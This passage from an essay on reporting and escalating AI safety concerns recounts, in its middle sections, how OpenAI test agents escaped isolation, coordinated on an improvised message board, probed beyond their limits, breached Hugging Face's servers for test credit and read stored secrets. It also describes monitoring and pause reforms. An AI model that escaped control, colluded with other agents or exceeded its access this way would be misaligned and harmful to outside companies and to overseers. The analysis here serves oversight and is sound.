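AI can now find possible flaws faster than people can check them. By 2 November Claude had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those, which left more than 31,000 without outside review. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. It has sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything, and the maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer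 tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported that other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

Reports of misbehavior could pile up in the same way. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a program that offered rewards for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions in five weeks and rewarded nine. The judges wanted examples that would persuade a wide audience, so the other 286 weren't necessarily false, but someone still had to assess them.

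A higher threshold for filing would reduce the backlog but lose the early, puzzling reports that matter most with AI agents. METR's two-stage plan is better because logging a night of odd agent behavior takes minutes, and the company can save its investigators for the few cases that look worst or keep recurring. The plan only works if someone reads the log for patterns, since similar entries from five teams would be a reason to stop testing, even if odd behavior by six agents in one test may be just a curiosity.

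A reporter can also do some of the checking in advance. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws that verifies every finding and attaches a proof before any maintainer sees it. Of its 120 reports, 80% have led to a fix. These figures are the developer's own, and the project is a tiny fraction of Glasswing's size, but the approach makes sense. The engineer's one test request on Thursday morning took a minute, and it meant the triager didn't have to wonder whether the route was still open.

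### What the record proves later

Suppose the process fails, the route stays open for two weeks, and the engineer writes to the attorney general. The report would then show that the security team had the log lines on Thursday morning, and the ticket history might show who opened them.

Courts give weight to records of this kind. American evidence rules generally exclude written statements offered as proof of their contents, but federal courts make an exception for business records, and California has a similar rule. The exception covers a record made at or near the time of the event, from the knowledge of someone in a position to know, as a regular part of the organisation's work. A numbered report in the company's system fits that description much better than notes the engineer kept at home.

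The record can help either side. If the ticket shows that the company closed the route by noon on Thursday, it is the company's best defence. If the engineer wrote that the model was "plotting to escape" but the transcripts show the model looking up a software manual, the company's lawyers will use the discrepancy to discredit the engineer's account.

Nelson and colleagues write that incident data is still evidence even when responders don't follow formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who has handled an item. They advise companies to consider a possible prosecution when deciding how long to keep the data. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also stop routinely deleting relevant records, including any that the test server's seven-day timer would erase.

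### When the report goes through lawyers

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often take charge of the investigation, partly because of legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. A related American rule, the work-product doctrine, gives some protection to documents prepared because of expected litigation. Both mainly protect the company, and an engineer who talks to its lawyers can't waive the company's privilege.

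The US Supreme Court held in a 1981 case involving the drug maker Upjohn that privilege can protect employees' communications with company lawyers but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether the open route broke SB 53 is probably protected, but the network log isn't. The engineer also can't make an ordinary security report privileged by copying in the legal department or typing "privileged" at the top.

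Companies have claimed legal protection for much more elaborate documents than an internal security report and still had to disclose them in lawsuits. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach, although the consultant had worked under the direction of the bank's lawyers. The bank already had a contract with the same firm for this type of work, and the court wasn't persuaded that the report would have looked much different without the lawsuits.

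It is reasonable to involve lawyers. Investigators may write more frankly about a colleague's mistake if they don't expect a plaintiff to read it, and the company needs advice on what it must tell regulators. But privilege depends on confidentiality, so lawyers have a reason to limit who sees the findings. The researchers who trained the model may never learn why six agents went online, and the engineer may hear only that "legal has it". A company can avoid much of this by keeping an ordinary technical record that everyone fixing the problem can read, and a separate file of legal advice. The engineer's report belongs in the technical record because the engineer knew about the 212 requests before any lawyer did.

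## Where reports stall: the warnings before the Hugging Face breach and other cases

The engineer's report now has a number, a date and a place in a queue, but it could still achieve nothing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had monitoring tools, on-call staff and incident responders, and three separate groups of its people noticed signs of trouble. Yet more than six weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

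Most of what is known about those weeks comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents built on two of the models got out of their isolated environment, shared information on a message board they improvised on an internal server, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to get credit on the test.

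| Date (2026) | Who knew | What they decided | What did not get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team that OpenAI doesn't identify | Not public | The incident leaders still didn't know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after a monitoring alert | The test need not stop | Their finding that agents were using a message board |
| 4 to 7 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Take the server offline, fix it, restart the tests | How much the agents' communication mattered |
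| 11 to 13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing | The breach itself |
| 16 to 17 July | Staff who learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Ask whether OpenAI's data was affected | That the intruders were OpenAI's own agents |
| 19 to 20 July | Responders, after an alert about other activity | Stop the tests and contact Hugging Face | |

### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI describes the first warning in one sentence. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of internet access that were against the rules. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team filed a report, told a manager or did nothing.

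This sighting may have been the most valuable of the three, because the model that later drove the attack was one of several that OpenAI was training in May and June. OpenAI found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. In late May OpenAI could still have changed what the model was learning, but by July closing a network route could not undo its habit of probing.

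The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but they may have had an obvious innocent one. The test asked models to hack, so an agent scanning a network could look like the test working as planned. The staff may have been satisfied once they knew which test the activity came from. They don't seem to have found out that agents had taken administrator control of the server a day earlier. The agents kept that control for another week.

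Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of the takeover. They shut the server down, removed the shared credentials that the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. This would have been a fast and competent response to an ordinary vulnerability. But on-call staff had traced the agents' message board eight days earlier, and according to OpenAI, its existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

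Rebuilding the server also wiped the agents' message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect. The leaders had therefore removed the board without understanding what it was. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

### How OpenAI found out

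Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI didn't notice, and it acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behavior were not running on these tests. Months earlier, the two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring during testing.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer. The alert that finally started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July and was about OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. Agents had attacked the network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

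On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to realise it was more than a concerned customer, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

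### Hindsight, or signals anyone could read?

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The accompanying post, published the same day, says they "should" have, and adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. The post therefore admits a fault that the report avoids admitting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over this and dozens of other incidents, so the difference may matter in court.

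Some critics think the signals were plain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that on several occasions a team saw the message board and decided not to halt the work or tell anyone more senior. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company knew in late May. Both accounts go beyond what OpenAI has disclosed. The May team may have told someone who then dropped the matter. A court might well treat one team's knowledge as the company's, but the people who restarted the tests in July had never heard what the May team knew, so they couldn't act on it.

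There is a reasonable argument that the three warnings stand out now because everyone knows what came next. The agents were taking a hacking test, they used previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Judging the staff on call on 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's account gives neither figure.

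Still, it took no foresight in May to see that an agent had internet access it wasn't supposed to have, even if people can be excused for not predicting an attack on another company. The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend, because by then the responders knew that someone or something had taken over an internal server, and the tests went ahead two days later. Leaders would have had a strong reason to wait if they had known about the message board, so much of the blame belongs to whatever stopped the June finding from reaching them.

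This account of OpenAI's staff comes entirely from OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, studying the agents rather than the employees. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. The May sighting falls outside both periods. The outsiders had no chance to ask what the internal team did next, which is the most important unanswered question about the warnings.

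### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI was adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing incident response plan. The protocol has four parts, and each corresponds to something that went wrong:

- Certain behaviors trigger escalation by themselves, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had occurred by late May.
- Someone must triage and escalate misbehavior whether a monitor or an employee spotted it.
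- The plan specifies which teams must take part, so that a case like the one on 5 July doesn't stay with security staff alone.
- It also specifies who may pause a run, who decides whether to notify affected outsiders, and who approves a restart.

OpenAI also now expects responders who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the requirement covers training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. On 27 June, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause it if someone had rated the alert as severe.

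Later changes rely less on people. In September OpenAI proposed that monitoring systems should alert an on-call person and automatically pause the run, and that developers should keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The models also stop if the system fails. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the job is safe to run.

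OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, goes furthest. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and continually has its strongest models try to break out so that it can find the gaps first. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. An internal group of safety leaders may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In July, by contrast, the tests resumed after a repair, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention a review of whether the model itself was safe to run again.

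The best evidence that any of this works comes from September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused that type of training for its frontier models. A similar sighting in May had led to no known action.

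OpenAI has also replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a weaker test because OpenAI ran it on its own records and had already used the lessons of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior.

Better monitors also solve only part of the problem. People noticed the misbehavior in May and a tool raised an alert in June, but OpenAI failed after the detection both times. For concerns that start with a person, the main change is a framework announced on 16 September that lets any employee flag misalignment for investigation and ask the company to disclose it publicly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the flags and decide whether to look further, according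 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The framework would at least have given the May team an obvious place to send its finding. It is harder to say whether employees will trust the process after October's disputed dismissals.

### Two warnings that reached the people in charge

A better way to reach senior managers would not have helped Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist whose story ProPublica reported in June 2024. In 2016, while investigating a break-in at a large technology company, Harris found a weakness in a Microsoft product that people used to log in to their work systems. An intruder who had already taken over a customer's login server could use it to pose as any employee and read material stored in the cloud, leaving little trace.

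Harris told ProPublica that he pressed Microsoft for years to deal with the weakness. The company's security response center decided that it didn't cross a "security boundary", since the attacker had to control the customer's server first. Harris then suggested a temporary fix to the product's managers: telling customers to switch off a feature that spared their staff a second login. By his account, the managers objected that this would alert hackers to the weakness and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning federal cloud business. They preferred to work on a long-term replacement. Harris left in August 2020. Months later, it emerged that Russian hackers had got into US government networks through software made by another company, SolarWinds, and had used the weakness to get at more data.

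The account of what managers said comes mainly from Harris. Microsoft replied that its assessment of the issue had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus. The company had a point about the boundary, because the hackers did need another way in first. That is a reason to rate the flaw lower, but a poor reason to leave customers unaware of it. Microsoft's managers had the information that OpenAI's leaders lacked in July 2026. If Harris is right, the managers understood it and decided that acting on it would cost too much.

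The second case concerns a user rather than a model. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated in June 2025 whether to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user, whose account an automated system had flagged for conversations involving gun violence. Some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

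OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account in June 2025 and considered going to the police. It said the conversations hadn't met its threshold at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The details of the debate come from the Journal's sources. Nobody can know whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting.

In this case, an automated system flagged the account, people read the conversations, and the disagreement reached those with the power to decide. The outcome then depended on the company's threshold for contacting police. A high threshold makes sense because people write violent fiction, vent and ask morbid questions, and a company that reported them all would send police to many innocent people's homes. But a threshold that requires imminent danger will miss someone who is months away from acting. OpenAI later told the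 Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would refer the same account to police today.

### Classification, authority, aggregation and cost

These cases show four different points at which a report can stop, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Classification comes first because it determines what people ask next. Once OpenAI's responders filed the July problem as a compromised server, they asked how to repair the server. Microsoft's response center asked whether the flaw crossed a boundary, and after deciding it didn't, had little reason to ask how much damage an intruder could do. A reporter can counter this by writing down the question that the category leaves out. In the engineer's case, that question is why six agents used the route.

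Authority here means who may act on the answer. The OpenAI employees who read the Canadian user's conversations could argue for calling the police, but others made the decision. That may be right for a step that exposes a customer to the police and can't be undone. If a company pauses a test, however, it loses some hours of computing and can restart the next morning, so it makes sense to let a fairly junior person do it alone. It also makes sense to require someone more senior for the restart, which was the riskier decision on 7 July.

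Reports can go unconnected even when everyone does their own job reasonably well. One OpenAI team had the May sighting, the on-call staff had the June alert and the incident responders had the broken server. Read separately, these look like an odd agent, a noisy test and a software flaw. Someone who had read all three would have seen agents getting past their limits and talking to each other for six weeks. The engineer can't fix this alone because they don't know what other teams have seen, but they can search for earlier cases about the same server and link them. The company also has to give one person the job of reading reports from across teams.

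The burden of stopping work is the hardest problem to fix with a procedure, because it falls immediately on the person who stops, while the harm from continuing may fall later on somebody else. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's tests resumed. Help Net Security puts the extra monitoring in OpenAI's reforms at an estimated 20% of the computing needed to run the models it covers, and the tighter security has delayed frontier research. Executives seem unlikely to have approved such measures in May on the basis of one team having seen an agent on the web.

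Someone who reports a problem can make it easier for managers to agree by asking for something small. The engineer asked the company to close one route before 11 p.m. and save the transcripts, instead of demanding an end to overnight tests. But a small request also makes it easy for managers to stop working on the problem once they have granted it. If the company closes the route, runs the next test at 11 and never opens the transcripts, it will have made much the same decision as OpenAI did on 7 July.

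## What makes a concern credible

The person who triages the engineer's report on Thursday has to decide whether six agents got out without permission, and whether that is a good enough reason to stop the 11 p.m. test. These questions are easy to confuse because a manager who calls a concern "not credible" may mean that it is probably false or that it isn't worth the trouble. People can also accept the facts and still do nothing. OpenAI's on-call staff did this with the June 2026 alert and, by Andrew Harris's account, Microsoft's managers did it with the weakness he found, so more proof would probably not have changed either decision.

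### Is it true?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, is a good way to think about whether a report is true:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the recipient is to see this evidence if the claim is true than if it is false.

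Suppose the barrier between the agents and the internet fails in 2% of the invented company's overnight tests, and the engineer's manager reads that some agents "seem to have reached the web". If managers get such a message after 50% of tests with a failure and 10% of tests without one, the likelihood ratio is 5. The message raises the odds of a failure from 2:98 to 10:98, so the probability of a failure is about 9%.

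The preserved logs and settings file are much stronger evidence. They could still be misleading, perhaps because a colleague allowed the access and forgot to update the settings, but that would be unusual. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds become 200 to 98, a probability of about 67%.

| What the recipient has | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 2% |
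| The chat message | 5 | 9% |
| Similar messages from two people who noticed it separately | 25 | 34% |
| Preserved logs and settings | 100 | 67% |

These numbers are illustrative, and few security teams would do this calculation. It is still a useful check on intuition, because in this example even very good evidence of a rare problem leaves a one-in-three chance that nothing is wrong.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the two people noticed the traffic independently. If the second engineer heard about it from the first, the second message adds almost no evidence and the chance stays near 9%. This is a problem in the private group chats where AI staff discuss safety, because forty people may repeat a worry based on one person's glance at a log.

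### Is it worth acting on?

Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A simple rule is to act when

probability × avoidable harm > cost of acting

Suppose that pausing the test costs $200,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and could avert $10 million of harm. Since $200,000 is 2% of $10 million, pausing is worthwhile if the probability that the concern is real exceeds 2%. The two-line chat message alone brings that probability to 9%, so the manager should pause the test even though the message is probably a false alarm.

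There is some reason to doubt that conclusion. About ten in eleven pauses prompted by such a message would be unnecessary, and a team that loses a night's work that often will soon resent whoever sends the messages. Because the threshold here happens to equal the prior, the company would also break even by pausing tests at random, and a company in that position needs better barriers more than better tips.

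The manager should usually check first. Requesting a web page from a test machine takes a minute, so it is worth doing almost regardless of how likely the concern is to be true. The manager has to choose between pausing and taking the risk only if nobody can finish the check before 11 p.m.

Only avoidable losses count towards the $10 million. If the agents sent data out on Tuesday, that loss doesn't count, because stopping Thursday's test won't bring the data back.

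It is harder to decide whose harm to count. If the manager counts only the developer's own $1 million of damage and leaves out the $9 million that would fall on outside companies, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. The logs would still justify a pause, but the chat message wouldn't. An engineer and a manager who agree that the chance is 9% can therefore disagree about the pause, and each think the other is being unreasonable about the evidence.

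### Why managers ignore warnings

Researchers who study failing software projects call one common response to bad news the "deaf effect". Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, use the term when a decision maker doesn't hear, ignores or overrules the news and continues a failing course of action.

Much of the evidence comes from role-playing experiments. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Cuellar, Keil and Johnson had an auditor report bad news about a project. They varied the auditor's expertise and whether participants heard that the auditor tended to "cry wolf". Participants found the message more relevant when it came from a credible auditor, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The reporter's gender also affected how relevant the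 message seemed, even though it has no bearing on whether a project is failing.

In an experiment reported in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007), 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems. They had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it for more testing, while management pressed for a launch. The reporter's credibility again affected their decision, as did whether reporting such problems was part of that person's job. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) reached the same conclusion about both factors, although Sarens and Nuijten describe its support for the effect of role as partial. The 2014 paper also found that men perceived less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the warning.

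Given the finding about roles, a remark about the agents' behavior might count for less from the engineer, whose job is to maintain servers, than from a safety researcher, even though only the engineer has read the logs. Asking a safety researcher to read the logs and add a comment would help. Filing a report would also help, because someone would then have the job of assessing it.

Students in a role-play may not respond to a concern as executives would, because a student who delays an imaginary launch loses nothing. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people, examined who blows the whistle and who suffers retaliation. It found that personal traits, the setting and the type of wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they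 did. It didn't cover whether managers believe what they hear, but the same gap between intention and action could easily affect the deaf-effect experiments.

Oelrich (2021) objects in *Intention without action* that researchers keep repeating this criticism of hypothetical studies without gathering much evidence for it. The experiments probably give a fair idea of which factors matter but a poor estimate of how much.

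Sarens and Nuijten studied 11 cases in which internal auditors felt that managers had ignored them. The researchers treated these auditors as credible because they met professional standards and were independent of management. Their credibility was evidently not enough to make managers listen. But the auditors chose the cases themselves and were the only source for them, so their warnings may have been less clear than they remember.

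Sarens and Nuijten cite research in which senior managers were especially inclined to disregard unfavourable information when a project was nearly finished. A report filed two days before a model's launch may therefore be taken less seriously than the same report filed two months earlier. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) found that managers were also more likely to ignore bad news if they overestimated their control over the project or saw the workplace as highly political.

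Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, found that decision makers were more likely to heed a warning from someone they saw as a partner. A manager should judge the report by the logs, regardless of whose side the engineer is on, but the engineer can easily make it sound less like an accusation by adding "I can close the route now if you approve it".

### What hotline records show

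NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management systems, publishes the largest set of figures on how companies judge real reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations it resolved, meaning its investigators found them at least partly correct. The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous ones.

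In terms of odds, a name roughly doubles the chance of success, from about 1 to 2 up to 1 to 1. It would be a mistake to conclude that anonymous reporters are twice as likely to be wrong. One reason is that people give their names more readily on some subjects than others, as these pooled figures from NAVEX show:

| Type of report | Share sent anonymously | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
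| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

A data leak usually leaves records, but a rude remark may come down to one person's word against another's. Some of the gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports must reflect this difference in subject. The figures for each channel are also evidence against anonymity itself being the cause. At the median, 71% of web reports and 50% of hotline reports were anonymous, yet organisations substantiated 39% of web reports and only 33% of hotline reports. Reports through other channels, generally in person, had the highest substantiation rate, at 60%.

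Anonymity makes it harder for investigators to ask questions. At the median, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up, so investigators often couldn't find out which server or which night the person meant. In NAVEX's data, 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones led to a confirmed finding, but these figures leave out cases closed for insufficient information. Those cases are probably mostly anonymous, and if so, the true gap is wider.

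A substantiation rate also measures what an employer accepted, which isn't always what happened. This matters most for retaliation, where the company is investigating its own managers and their motives are hard to prove. The 16% rate could mean that most retaliation complaints are mistaken, that investigators are reluctant to uphold them, or both, and the figures don't show which. The data also include few reports resembling the engineer's finding, since product quality and safety made up less than 1% of the total.

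A company can easily get zero reports by not telling staff that its hotline exists. Executives may still see a large number of reports as a sign of a badly run company. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch write that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to a summary by the anti-corruption research centre U4. A shorter account, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), interprets a high volume of reports as evidence that managers are trying to address problems early.

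That interpretation is plausible, but the study is correlational. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also typically older and more profitable, so they may have had better lawyers and compliance staff for reasons unrelated to the hotline. Fewer lawsuits could also mean that companies settled complaints quietly rather than behaved better. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that the data came from NAVEX, so every company in the sample had already bought a reporting system. The study is decent evidence against treating a busy hotline as a scandal, but it doesn't show that a company can avoid fines by collecting more reports.

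### What the reporter can change

The engineer has little influence over a manager's deadline or attitude to risk, but can do a lot to strengthen the evidence. First-hand evidence helps most, because each retelling can add a mistake. An engineer who has read the log is less likely to be wrong than one who heard about it from someone in infrastructure.

Specific claims make a concern more credible when the recipient can check them. Anyone with access to the log can count the 212 requests in a few minutes, and someone who was guessing would probably not give a number that is so easy to refute. Detail can also mislead, because a vivid story sounds more convincing even if nobody can verify it. AI has made this worse, because a model can now write a polished technical description of a flaw that doesn't exist. Such a description used to be a weak sign that the writer had done some work.

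Expertise makes a claim more credible only if the claim falls within that expertise. An infrastructure engineer is well placed to judge whether traffic left the network, but much less able to judge why six AI agents went looking for a way out. If the engineer's report separates these two claims, readers can find the first credible without having to trust the engineer's judgment on the second. The best corroboration comes from someone with different evidence, such as a safety researcher who has read the agents' transcripts. A second infrastructure engineer reading the same log could catch a misreading, but not a fault in the log itself.

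Linking a concern to the company's own written commitment raises the stakes, because a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty under SB 53. It also makes the concern easier to discuss. A manager can dispute at length whether agents on the web are dangerous, but has much less to dispute if the company has promised in its framework to test without internet access. The link doesn't make the finding any truer, though, and a company's promises are an unreliable guide to danger, because a breach may be trivial and an alarming finding may not breach any commitment.

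A small, concrete request, like the engineer's to close one route, lowers the cost of acting on a report. Changing one network rule might cost $200 of somebody's time. Against $10 million of avoidable harm, that lowers the threshold for acting from 2% to 0.002%, so the change is worth making even if the manager thinks the report is almost certainly wrong.

### When credibility and truth part

The experiments suggest that a recipient may take a log less seriously if a new hire sends it, even though it contains the same 212 requests whoever finds it. New hires seem to expect this. Some of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet because they were inexperienced, new or low in rank. It is reasonable to consider who is speaking when their word is the only evidence, but if a log is attached, the recipient should read it before looking at the sender's name.

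A record of false alarms is also a worse guide to credibility than it seems. In the example, a pause was justified at 9%, so someone who raises the alarm exactly when they should will be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and colleagues will start to say that this person cries wolf. A better test is whether reasonable evidence supported the alarms at the time. American whistleblower law applies a similar standard, reasonable cause.

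New kinds of danger are the hardest to assess, because the prior comes from experience and there is no experience of them. In June 2026, a responder who relied on past cases would have put the chance of anything like the July break-in near zero. If the prior for the engineer's finding were 0.1% instead of 2%, the same logs would raise it to only 9%. Most people would find a claim with a 9% chance of being true unconvincing, but 9% is still well above the 2% threshold for a pause.

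This reasoning lets anyone meet the threshold by imagining a large enough disaster. If an employee claims a one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 million, which would be enough to justify a $200,000 pause. A company that accepted such arguments could be made to pause any test.

The objection is sound, and the formula does not resolve it. The recipient has to ask for evidence of the size of the harm as well as of the fault, including an explanation of how the fault would lead to the harm. The engineer can explain that the agents have a working internet connection, that nobody knows why they used it, and that forty more agents will have it tonight. This is far from proof of a catastrophe, but it is much better evidence than an imagined number.

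### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

The best-known security warning by an OpenAI employee before 2026 went to the company's board. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo the year before calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members.

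By his account, the board then pressed executives about security, the executives were angry, and human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, first reported the company's reason, citing a person with knowledge of the matter.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive reference. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He said this was no secret, because the company had publicly announced a four-year plan for its alignment work. He also said OpenAI had accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and had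 told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. He conceded that he had sometimes been annoying about security and not always diplomatic.

Transformer asked OpenAI for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but OpenAI did not respond. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the employee's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the Times report.

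The same report revealed that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data had been taken. According to a longer version of Bourgeois's statement, quoted in *Hacker infiltrated OpenAI’s messaging system and ‘stole details’ about AI tech* (Bedigan, 2024), OpenAI dealt with this incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. That conflicts with his account, in which an incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He may have meant a different incident, or one side may have the dates wrong.

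The 2023 breach makes his warning only somewhat more likely to be true, because well-defended companies also have break-ins, though fewer than companies with weak security, and this hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Still, if one person with no known government backing could read the staff forum, it was reasonable to ask what a foreign intelligence service could do. Aschenbrenner's degree was in mathematics, statistics and economics, and his job was alignment research, not network security. The deaf-effect experiments suggest that both facts would make people less likely to heed his warning.

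If his account is right, however, the board found the memo credible enough to question executives about it, and the executives objected for that reason. A more careful memo might have persuaded the board more without making the executives any less angry.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns and that the company later dismissed him, but they disagree about whether the concerns contributed to the dismissal. His version is detailed, and he told it publicly after turning down equity worth close to $1 million that came with a non-disclosure agreement. But he and OpenAI have equally obvious, opposing interests in whether people believe it fired him for a warning. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also gave mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing three safety researchers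 in October 2026. That could reflect a consistent policy on confidentiality or a convenient explanation. Without the written warning and a record of Aschenbrenner's dismissal meeting, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed him because of the memo.

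## Formal internal channels: hotlines, compliance offices and boards
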